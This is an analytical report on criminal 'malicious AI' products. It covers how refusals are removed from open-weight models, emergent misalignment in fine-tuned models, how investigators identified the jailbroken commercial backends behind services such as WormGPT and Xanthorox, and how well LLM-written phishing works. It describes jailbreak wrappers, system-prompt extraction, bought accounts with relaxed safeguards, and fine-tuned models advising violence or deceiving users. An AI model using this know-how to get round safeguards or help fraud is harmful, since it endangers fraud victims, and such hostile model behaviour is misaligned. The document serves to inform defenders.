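In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards against tampering within several hundred steps, and often fewer (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). They also trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. These models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million words and word-pieces of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added later. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information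 placed in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by training it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general ability. Making it more dangerous was much harder. They tried to maximise its skill in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but overall the result still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. For hacking, they also briefly tried ordinary fine-tuning on examples, which helped very little.

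The large contrast between the two tasks casts doubt on sellers' claims about special training, although OpenAI had an interest in finding that its release was safe, and open-weight models have improved since 2025. Fine-tuning a small model on malware will probably make it less likely to refuse requests, but no better at programming. A criminal who wants better code would do better to start from a stronger model. Phishing, by contrast, depends mainly on writing ability, which any decent chatbot already has.

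### What the count of 11,598 includes

Uncensored models are plentiful because refusals are so easy to remove. Lin and colleagues mapped 17,104 models, which they found mostly by searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of 41 well-known models. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as aligned, then used these to train a neural network to classify the rest. The network was right almost 99% of the time in tests on models with known labels.

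The study classed 11,598 models as uncensored, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. The researchers had searched specifically for uncensored models, which made up two thirds of the models they mapped. Their share of all language models on Hugging Face is much smaller, since the site already held over 700,000 in June 2024.

The test sample consisted of twelve randomly chosen models made by each of four methods, plus the models they were derived from. Each model was asked 55 harmful questions, and an answer counted as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases. The table gives the results by method and combines the two kinds of fine-tuning. It also includes compression, which shrinks a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware and isn't meant to affect refusals.

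| Method | Uncensored models found | Questions answered by the original models | Questions answered by the resulting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 21% | 78% |
| Suppressing refusals | 548 | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 744 | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 72% | 68% |

The description of the method implies that only 48 of the 84 models confirmed as uncensored were drawn at random, and that the other 36 were models from which those 48 were derived. The uncensored models still refused some questions, answering 69% on average, compared with 23% for the 22 aligned models in the test. They answered 89% of questions about malware and 79% of those about fraud. Compressed copies make up three quarters of the total, but the researchers drew only twelve of them. Even a perfect result on twelve models is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high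 as about 22%.

The larger problem is how people interpret the number. Without the 8,647 compressed copies, which are mostly smaller files of models that exist elsewhere, fewer than 3,000 models remain. Many of the most popular have nothing to do with crime. Five of the ten most downloaded, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, are base models that never had refusals to remove. Those five account for some 50 million of the roughly 179 million downloads that the study's averages imply. Several others in the top ten are ordinary chat models, including two from Mistral.

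The developers' own descriptions also suggest that many of these models were built for purposes other than crime. Thousands advertise erotic role-play, sexual content or general uncensored conversation, while 413 advertise offensive cybersecurity and 807 unrestricted coding, with some overlap. But a criminal could use a general-purpose model for the same ends as one made for crime. The figure of 11,598 is best read as a rough count of the models available to criminals, and is very weak evidence of how many people have built models with criminal intent.

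Later counts are similar in size and have similar limits. Sokhansanj found 8,608 model pages by searching for terms that included "uncensored" and "roleplay". These models had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When tested, 20 of the modified models complied at least partly with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unmodified ones, and small models were sometimes as compliant as large ones. 10a Labs separated originals from copies and counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. The originals include only models whose makers deliberately weakened the safeguards, so 3,471 is probably the better estimate of how often people have done this, although a language model again did the sorting and its work was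 not checked.

### When narrow training makes a model broadly hostile

Training on harmful examples can have effects the operator did not intend. A team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

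Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and other subjects. After GPT-4o was trained to give wrong advice about cars, it was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect. When the researchers mixed good and bad answers, the share of bad answers needed to produce the effect ranged from a quarter to three quarters, depending on the subject.

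In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many sorts of character, including villains. The researchers think that fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens a villainous character, because this makes the advice more probable and so lowers the training penalty, and that the same character then gives bad advice on other subjects, such as robbing banks. They looked for such characters in the model's internal activity and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

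A model with this personality would be a nuisance for most criminal work. A fraudster who asks how to launder money wants help deceiving the bank, but a broadly hostile model may deceive the fraudster too. The personality might still appeal to a vendor of "evil AI", and a talent for deceit could perhaps be useful in a chatbot that talks to victims directly.

Measurements by Domingues and colleagues suggest that such training would give the operator a less truthful model that refuses about as often as before. They scored eight kinds of bad behavior by the increase in bad answers as a fraction of the largest increase possible. If *r* is the share of bad answers before training and *r*′ the share afterwards, the score is (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*), so a rise from 50% to 80% scores 0.6. Averaged over all the training sets and behaviors, the worst-affected model scored 0.57. Deception rose in every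 model, though only trivially in one. The average refusal rate, which the operator wants to reduce, changed by between six points down and four points up.

The two most recently released models in the study were the least affected, with scores of 0.08 and 0.001. The model that scored 0.001 has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method reached only part of it, which may explain the low score.

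None of these researchers tested a criminal service. They mostly trained models on bad answers to innocent questions, while a competent phishing gang would train its model to answer criminal requests well. The closest comparison may be a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Wang and colleagues found that it had a few narrow faults, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but was not generally hostile. An operator who removes a model's refusals without otherwise changing it can therefore expect it to be fairly obedient.

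An operator who accidentally makes a model misaligned may be able to repair it. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice worked almost as well.

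## What have investigators found behind the products?

Investigators have identified the models behind about a dozen malicious services, and none of the sellers had made their own. Most of the services used a commercial model through its API, and a few used open-weight models. The models behind many other services are still unknown, and the available methods are much better at identifying a model used through an API than one running on the seller's own computer.

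### The services of 2023

The Malla study by Lin and colleagues, published in January 2024, was the first systematic attempt to find out what these services ran on. The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 keywords related to language models and collected 13,353 listings, covering the end of November 2022 to October 2023. They filtered the listings with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised malicious services, and these covered 14 services from 11 sellers.

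The researchers obtained nine of the 14, two for free and seven by buying them. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackHatGPT but never received access, and the seller of DarkBERT turned them away after they asked what it could do. Forum users reported the same experience with WormGPT and described FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD as scams. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* also reports that FraudGPT's seller cheated several people.

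The study's other 198 examples were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two platforms where anyone can set up a chatbot by choosing a model and writing instructions for it. A keyword search found 749 candidates, and a text filter flagged 571 of them as suspicious. The researchers tested these with the kinds of request shown in sellers' advertisements, sending each request three times, and kept every chatbot that gave at least one usable answer, such as code that compiled. The platforms' pages name the model each chatbot uses, and 174 of the 198 used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time. This is poor evidence on whether criminals train their own models, because the chatbots' makers had to choose from the models the platforms offered.

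The nine services are a better test. Two of them, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were jailbreak prompts for use with someone else's model. For the other seven, the researchers looked for visible traces of the backend. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as source code, which showed the model each program called. XXXGPT had a demonstration copy on Poe, where the page listed the model. The remaining four ran on websites, so the researchers examined the data passing between each site and their own browser. This works if the request or reply includes the model's name. If the seller's server contacts the model's supplier itself, the customer may see only the seller's server. The result was inconclusive for three of the four sites.

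| Service | Backend | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Source code |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Source code |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Hosting page |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Network traffic |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Writing style, and a label in the traffic |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Writing style, and a statement on its chat page |
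| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (open-weight) | Writing style, and a download link |

To settle the three doubtful cases, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise a model by how it writes. They sent 20 requests for malicious code to each of six candidate models. They made each request six times at each of 21 settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. This produced 15,120 answers, six of which failed. A program converted the text and code in each answer into a list of numbers, and a neural network learned which lists came from which model.

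On answers held back from training, the classifier had a precision of 0.87 (the share of answers credited to a model that came from it) and a recall of 0.87 (the share of a model's answers that were credited to it). It got roughly one answer in eight wrong, whereas guessing among six models would get five in six wrong.

This is good performance, but the classifier can only choose among the six models it knows. Given an answer from a seventh, it will still name one of the six. The seller's own instructions may also change a model's style. The three identifications are believable mainly because each agrees with a separate clue. For DarkGPT there was some later support too. OpenAI retired both Davinci models on 4 January 2024, and DarkGPT stopped working, as did WolfGPT and Evil-GPT. (The DarkGPT that Trellix found on Telegram in 2026 must therefore run on something else, whoever sells it.)

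Including the free chatbots brought the total to eight backends: the four in the table, GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model fine-tuned for role-play. No criminal seller built any of them. The most important gap is the original WormGPT, which has the best claim to special training. The researchers included GPT-J, its supposed backend, among the six candidates, but they had no WormGPT answers to compare with GPT-J's.

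### Two later WormGPTs

Since then, investigators have mostly studied one product at a time. In June 2025 the network security company Cato Networks reported on the two WormGPTs that xzin0vich and keanu had advertised on BreachForums. Its researcher Vitaly Simonovich got access to both, which were Telegram chatbots, and found them largely as uncensored as their sellers had promised.

According to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, both chatbots had instructions to keep their system prompts secret, but Simonovich got past them. The keanu version then identified its model as Grok. The instructions he recovered from the xzin0vich version told the model not to answer like the standard Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

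A chatbot's statement about its own identity is weak evidence. A model cannot look up what it is, so it can give its name only if its training or instructions supplied one, and the web pages it was trained on often contain the names of other chatbots. An operator can also tell it to give a false name. The Mixtral finding is a little stronger because it rests on the operator's instructions, and an operator who had connected a different model would have had no reason to mention Mixtral. However, the chatbot also produced the text of those instructions, and it could have garbled or invented parts of it.

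Neither xAI nor Mistral replied to reporters, so neither confirmed that its model was used. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* states that Cato "confirmed" both backends, which is too strong. CyberScoop's "likely" is about right. Simonovich's broader conclusion, that these were existing models with new instructions rather than models built from scratch, is safer than naming Grok or Mixtral. He left open whether the sellers had also trained the models on illicit data.

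Even if investigators were certain that xzin0vich used Mixtral, they would not know whether he rented it or hosted it himself, because, as The Record points out, anyone can run Mixtral on their own machines. There was no such doubt about Grok at the time, because xAI ran it and sold access.

### Xanthorox and its supplier

The seller of Xanthorox made more specific claims than anyone else in this market. He said that it used custom-built models on dedicated servers and didn't depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes how three Trend Micro researchers, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, tested these claims by questioning the chatbot by hand and with a scanning tool that their company was about to release.

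Researchers easily got Xanthorox to reveal its system prompt. The chatbot produced the same text on repeated attempts, and sometimes without being asked, so it is unlikely to have invented it. Much of the prompt consisted of instructions to disregard guidelines and moral limits. The rest described some tools and a flirtatious female persona, and the researchers could see no criminal use for the persona.

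Investigators found it odd that someone who had built his own model would need to jailbreak it. This is a good argument against the claim that the model was custom-built for crime, but a weaker one against the claim that it ran on dedicated servers, since a seller who had downloaded an ordinary aligned model would also need to overcome its refusals.

When the researchers asked about the underlying model, Xanthorox repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. If that was true, the model was not running on Xanthorox's own servers either. Google releases some models for download under the name Gemma, but Gemini runs only on Google's infrastructure. The researchers also inferred the exact version, Gemini Pro 1.0, from the amount of text that Xanthorox said it could handle at once. That is a guess, because it relies on another of the chatbot's statements about itself.

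This case is stronger than Cato's because the researchers took their findings to Google, which investigated and replied that "Xanthorox was accessing our models" in violation of its rules. Google can check its own records of who sends it requests, which no outside tester can do. It also had little to gain from admitting that a criminal service was running on Gemini.

In February 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported that Xanthorox ran on several third-party and commercial products, including Gemini, and was not a custom AI. The group said the seller had joined these products together with four open-source AI programs. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service, but Rapid7 was still listing Xanthorox's prices in June. If the service still worked then, it presumably had another backend. Sancho and his colleagues had already thought it might switch between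 several.

Nobody has established whether the seller fine-tuned Gemini. Sancho and colleagues think he did, because Xanthorox produced consistent summaries of its fine-tuning data, which seemed to consist mostly of examples of an uninhibited personality. But a model cannot inspect its training data, and these summaries may just paraphrase its system prompt. The tests give some reason to think he had not trained it much on hacking. Xanthorox lacked information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities, and it had neither internet access nor a document collection for looking them up. The interface offered web browsing, but the option returned an error. The researchers suspect the seller could not allow browsing because Google might have noticed what his customers were doing.

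They did not test the seller's other product, a coding agent. Judging from his demonstration video, it runs on the customer's machine but sends its requests to the same Xanthorox model. "Runs locally" can therefore describe the program a customer installs even when the model runs elsewhere.

KawaiiGPT's claim to a custom model fares no better. Trend Micro lists its backends as Gemini and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi-K2.

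### What Kriminal's code does and doesn't establish

The list of suppliers that ThreatDown found in Kriminal's code seems to have been meant for the operators, because each supplier has a link beside it to the page where the operators top up their credit. It is hard to see why anyone would have faked the list, since it contradicts Kriminal's own advertising.

Besides Grok, the list includes OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different models. Kriminal used it to reach Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3 for its specialist characters. Web searches went through a company called Tavily, which was also the chatbot's answer when ThreatDown asked who provided its searches. This match is arguably stronger evidence than the chatbot's answer that it was Grok 4, because a model is more likely to produce a famous name like Grok by chance than a lesser-known one like Tavily.

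The evidence about Claude is weaker. Kriminal offers it for work on long documents under the label "Cipher", at 15 cents a message compared with 10 for Grok. The code names Claude but does not show where Kriminal gets it, and the chatbot did not confirm it. SecureWorld rightly treats Grok as the better-supported finding, since it has two kinds of evidence and Claude has one. ThreatDown mentions the gap in its own table of suppliers, but then states as fact that Claude is "handling long-context analysis". A seller has an obvious motive to advertise a well-known model whether or not he can supply it.

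The code that a website sends to its visitors is also limited as evidence. It shows how the operators set up the site, but any requests to xAI would leave from Kriminal's server, where ThreatDown could not observe them. The code and the chatbot gave different versions of Grok, so at least one of them was wrong or out of date. xAI could clear this up, as Google did for Xanthorox. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), xAI had not said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts when the findings came out, although its terms forbid both jailbreaking Grok and reselling its answers.

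### A service whose source code leaked

Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, had better evidence than the other investigators because it worked from a service's leaked source code. It published the results on 1 December 2026 with the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University in St Petersburg, as part of a wider study of AI and cybersecurity. Antipov (2026) gives a fairly full account in *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* ("Hackers got conned too"), published on a news site that carries the company's advertising.

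The service was an open-weight Mistral model with a system prompt for acting as an AI without restrictions. It based its answers on publicly available articles about cybersecurity. The seller had also advertised two features that did not exist: automatic port scanning, which checks a computer for ways in, and the generation of polymorphic viruses, which change their form to escape detection. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

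Source code can show that an advertised feature doesn't exist. This is very hard to establish by chatting with a bot, because a failed request might only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. The published accounts of the leak do not name the service, so nobody else can check the finding or tell whether it concerns one of the better-known brands. Positive Technologies found that sellers charge between $60 and $700 for access to ordinary models presented as special hacking AI. The leak is direct evidence about only one of those sellers.

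Sellers tend to claim both that their model is specially built and that they host it themselves. This case shows why the two claims need separate checks. Mistral's open-weight models are free to download, so the seller could have been running one on his own server. A promise of self-hosting would then have been true, even though the "hacking AI" was not specially built.

### The backends nobody has identified

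A model that runs on the seller's own server is the hardest to identify. The customer's browser communicates only with that server, and no outside supplier has records to check. Classifying the model by its writing style is little help when the candidates include thousands of modified open-weight models, many of them nearly identical. The solved cases therefore probably overstate the share of services that rent access to another company's model. They involve sellers who left a supplier's name in their code, used a company that was willing to investigate, or lost control of their files.

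For this reason, the claims that MessiahGPT and Luciferus run on their sellers' own models remain untested, and nobody has shown that either of them, or WormGPT 4, is a wrapper. The version of APEX AI that supposedly runs on the buyer's computer should be easier to check, because the model file would have to be stored there and a buyer could compare it with public models. No one has reported doing so.

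There are also some signs that sellers are trying to build more themselves. Cato's researchers told The Record they had some evidence of criminals recruiting AI experts to make custom uncensored models. Flashpoint's claim of a move to private systems would support this, though it is hard to check. Sellers have many existing models to build on. In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose makers openly labelled them as uncensored or something similar, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days.

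Building a model is much harder than running a downloaded one. Trend Micro's review of 2025 found homegrown models on criminals' own infrastructure "notably absent", which it attributed to the resources that training requires. It also judged the uncensored models that people can run at home to be weaker than Gemini. Cisco Talos adds that the computing power these models need limits their usefulness to criminals. Google reported in February that criminals "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature ones instead. AhnLab describes the market similarly, but it summarises other people's findings, so its account is not further evidence.

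Google's view is also partial, because it sees misuse of its own products far more clearly than misuse of models on private servers. But its researchers also read the English- and Russian-language forums where a malicious model would be sold. On current evidence, sellers who claim to have trained a model from scratch are probably lying, though a claim to host a modified open-weight model may well be true.

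Rented backends may become harder to trace. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals and state-backed hackers were reaching commercial models through relays, which pass on requests from many users, and through pools of accounts they register automatically and then discard. Others use API keys stolen from customers. In such cases the supplier may notice the misuse but be unable to tell which criminal product, if any, the requests came from.

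## How does a malicious model differ from a jailbroken chatbot?

A jailbroken chatbot is still trained to refuse harmful requests, and the jailbreak usually works for only one conversation. The chatbot also runs on someone else's computer, whereas anyone who downloads an uncensored model can keep it permanently. As far as investigators can tell, most products sold as malicious models are closer to jailbroken chatbots. Criminals also use stolen or resold chatbot accounts.

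| | User jailbreaks a public chatbot | Wrapper that sells a jailbreak | Stolen or resold access | Uncensored model on the operator's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The user's messages | The system prompt | Who is using the account | The weights, unless the model never had refusals |
| How long it lasts | One conversation, or until the developer fixes the weakness | Until the prompt fails or the supplier closes the account | Until the supplier or the account's owner notices | Indefinitely |
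| Who can see the requests | The developer | The seller and the supplier | The supplier and any reseller in between | The operator |
| Who can end it | The developer | The supplier or the seller | The supplier or the account's owner | The operator, or the owner of a rented machine |
| How capable it is | As capable as the public chatbot | As capable as the rented model | Up to the best commercial models | Some months behind the best commercial models, and further behind on home hardware |

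A wrapper's supplier sees all the customers' requests under the seller's account. It may not know who the customers are, but it can cut them all off by closing that account.

### One request, two routes

Suppose a fraudster wants an email in which a building supplier asks a customer to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. If he openly asks a public chatbot to write it, the model will probably refuse, so he has to disguise the request. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes forum users complaining that they have to pose as a "certified information security specialist" to get an answer.

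If the disguise works, the answer may still have to pass the company's output filter. This email might get through because it looks much like an honest one. But the company can also keep a record of the conversation, linked to an account. If that record shows two hundred emails about new bank details, written in the names of different suppliers, the company has much stronger evidence of fraud than one email would provide, and it can close the account.

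If the fraudster puts the same request to an uncensored model on his own computer, he can ask openly and will usually get his email. The developer's output filter runs on the developer's servers and isn't part of the download. He has no account to lose, and nobody else has a record of what he asked. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

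Refusal is the only one of these safeguards that comes with the weights, and it offers little protection even if nobody has removed it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused the hacking tasks that AISI set it, but a few repeat attempts got past these refusals. A run of refused requests could attract attention on a commercial service, but nobody sees them on a private machine.

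Whether a malicious model or a jailbroken chatbot writes the email, it still has to get past the customer's spam filter and whoever approves the payment.

### How OpenAI ended three services without trying

In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that the company would retire a group of older models on 4 January 2024, including the two Davinci models behind WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on its newer chat interface, which already accounted for 97% of the use of its GPT models through the API, and to make better use of its computing capacity. The announcement does not mention crime. All three services stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models.

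WolfGPT and Evil-GPT went on sale after this announcement, when their backend already had a published end date. Lin and colleagues list all three services as running on uncensored models, presumably because the Davinci models refused so few requests. An uncensored model can therefore still belong to a company that can shut it down.

The sellers could probably have saved their products. OpenAI offered a replacement trained similarly to the newer Davinci model, and developers mainly had to change the model name in their requests. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as source code, so a buyer with some programming skill could also have tried this. Perhaps the replacement refused too many requests, or the sellers had lost interest. A supplier can disable a wrapper by accident, but a seller who maintains the product may be able to move it to another model. The seller of Xanthorox was apparently still in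 business months after Google closed his accounts.

Lin and colleagues found that only four of the nine services they had obtained were still available in March 2024. The three that relied on Davinci were gone, and so were BadGPT and EscapeGPT, because the websites hosting them had shut down. FreedomGPT, the only one of the nine with an open-weight backend, was still available, which fits the idea that such services last longer. But so was XXXGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and nine services are too few to settle the matter. Of the 25 advertisements for services, 24 were still up.

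Companies that can end a service do not always do so. XXXGPT's demonstration copy stayed on Poe from July 2023 to March 2024, although it clearly broke Poe's rules. In autumn 2023 the researchers also told Poe and FlowGPT about the free criminal chatbots they had found, but 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT remained available.

### Stolen and resold access

A criminal who uses someone else's account gets the full commercial model, and the account's owner may be billed for it. To the supplier, the requests seem to come from a legitimate customer. But an ordinary stolen account only solves the problem of identity and payment. The thief still needs a jailbreak, because the model refuses the same requests it would refuse from anyone else.

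Accounts with special permissions are more useful. Some AI companies give vetted security teams access with looser restrictions so they can do work that resembles an attack. ReliaQuest found forum users discussing how to get into these programs. One called such accounts the only stable option. He considered Anthropic's Fable 5 smarter but preferred the accounts because a model is "useless for our purposes if you can't bypass its restrictions". Another user said he had paid $500 for one. A seller then began offering them at $140 and later raised the price to as much as $600, citing "high demand". The seller also advertised API keys at 80% off the official price.

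ReliaQuest could not verify any of these offers. Sellers commonly claim high demand to attract buyers, and those in this market have often taken payment and delivered nothing. If the accounts are real, though, they come closest to combining a strong model with few refusals, because the supplier itself has relaxed the safeguards. The reported price was $500, while the same review found an imitation WormGPT for $15 or $50 a month. The supplier can also still see what a trusted account is used for and withdraw it.

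### How far behind are the models that nobody can switch off?

Criminals who want full control have to use an open-weight model, and the best of these are weaker than the best commercial models. Researchers usually express the gap as a period of time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines several tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

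The research group Epoch AI averaged the gap over the first months of 2026, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied Epoch's method to hacking alone. AISI and CAISI (2026) looked for the closed model that each open-weight model most resembled. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
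|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

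All of these are shorter than the lag of about a year that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated. AISI also found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the six to ten months it saw through most of 2025. On AISI's 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting success against a real company.

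The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so Kimi's three months could be nearly six. But private tests often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose faults may make the models look worse than they are. AI companies also have unreleased models stronger than any in these comparisons, but criminals can't rent them.

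For a criminal working at home, hardware matters more than any of this. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits, or half a byte, each, they take up some 550 gigabytes, while a good consumer graphics card has around 32 gigabytes of memory. The criminal can rent a larger machine, which its owner can turn off, or use a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from a year or less before. So the lag for a model run privately at home may be closer to a year than to Kimi's three months.

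A model that is months behind the leading models can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The lag hardly matters for phishing, which needs only decent writing.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. One run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model got less far. ReliaQuest thinks forum users are moving toward uncensored open-weight models and accepting weaker performance because they find these models predictable and private.

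### Does the difference matter in practice?

There is a good argument that a malicious model doesn't differ from a jailbroken chatbot. If most malicious services are wrappers, then "malicious model" is mostly a marketing term for a jailbroken chatbot, and the victim of a fake invoice loses the same money either way. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, argued in SecureWorld that defenders should stop trying to identify which model produced an attack and instead ask whose login the attacker is using, what it gives access to and whether the behavior makes sense.

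For a company defending its own network, Nahum is probably right. An accounts department can't tell from an email whether Grok or a downloaded model wrote it, and should check the new bank details either way. But the difference matters a lot to anyone trying to stop the service. If a developer trains its commercial model to resist a jailbreak, the change affects everyone who uses that model, including the wrappers, but not a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded.

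*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer. Even if GLM-5.3 had done as well as Claude, the result would mean little for people who run it themselves, since they can circumvent the safeguards however robust these are, as CAISI points out.

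The claim that most products are wrappers does not cover criminals who download a model for their own use and sell nothing. If ReliaQuest is right about the shift to open-weight models, wrappers could remain the most common product while accounting for a shrinking share of criminal use.

Action against a wrapper may not stop it for long, either. Kriminal's code already lists other models besides Grok, so its operators could switch if xAI cut them off. They might have to accept a weaker model, which ReliaQuest considers a reason to keep improving safeguards even though they will never be perfect. How much this helps depends on how far open-weight models lag behind commercial ones. If the lag is three to eight months, a criminal who loses access to today's best commercial model can expect to download something similar within the year. AISI regards that lag as time for defenders to prepare,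 since they can use the stronger models now.

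## How convincing is the phishing these models write?

Mainstream language models can write phishing emails that work. In trials with real inboxes, between 4% and 54% of recipients clicked on such emails. Much of that spread comes from how much the writer knew about each recipient and how the researchers ran the trial. Researchers have done much less testing of the products criminals buy. In the most informative test so far, people recognised phishing emails from those products more easily than ordinary phishing emails.

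### What a model adds and what it leaves out

A phishing email needs a believable story, a request and usually a link. A language model can write the story and the request in most major languages, so a gang no longer needs a fluent speaker for each country it targets. It can also write a different version for every recipient. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, point out that this variation weakens filters that look for copies of known phishing emails.

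Gathering personal details used to be the most laborious part of spear phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for each target and wrote an email from what it found. The information was accurate and useful for 88% of targets, and for 4% it concerned the wrong person. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person.

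A model can also keep up a conversation for days and apparently build enough trust to get a favour. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent built on Claude and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%, a difference of about six people. The human partners had only six hours' training and recommended a different app, so the AI might not outdo an experienced fraudster.

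A phisher who has a model write the email still needs a sending address that filters will accept, a server for the fake login page and a way to turn stolen passwords or card numbers into cash. *SoK*, a 2025 review by Chen, Wu and colleagues of 56 papers on phishing by language models, treats domain registration, delivery and password harvesting as separate operations outside its subject. A campaign can fail at delivery alone. Heiding and colleagues wanted to use real spam from their own inboxes as a comparison, but many email programs blocked it until they had toned it down. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said that even in romance-fraud gangs that use ChatGPT every day, senior staff take over when it is time to extract the money.

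### The emails and websites of real services

Lin and colleagues, whose Malla study identified the backends of several malicious services, also tested whether the services' phishing deceives people. They recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 83 participants after discarding rushed or incomplete answers. Each participant judged whether nine emails and nine websites, drawn at random from a pool, were phishing. A third of the pool came from malicious services, a third was phishing that predated the release of GPT-3.5, and a third was genuine.

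| Share of responses that called it phishing | From malicious services | Older phishing | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 78.05% | 69.32% | 37% to 39% |
| Websites | 72.93% | 57.92% | 44.81% |

(The study prints 39.2% for genuine emails, but its own count of 93 responses out of 250 gives 37.2%.)

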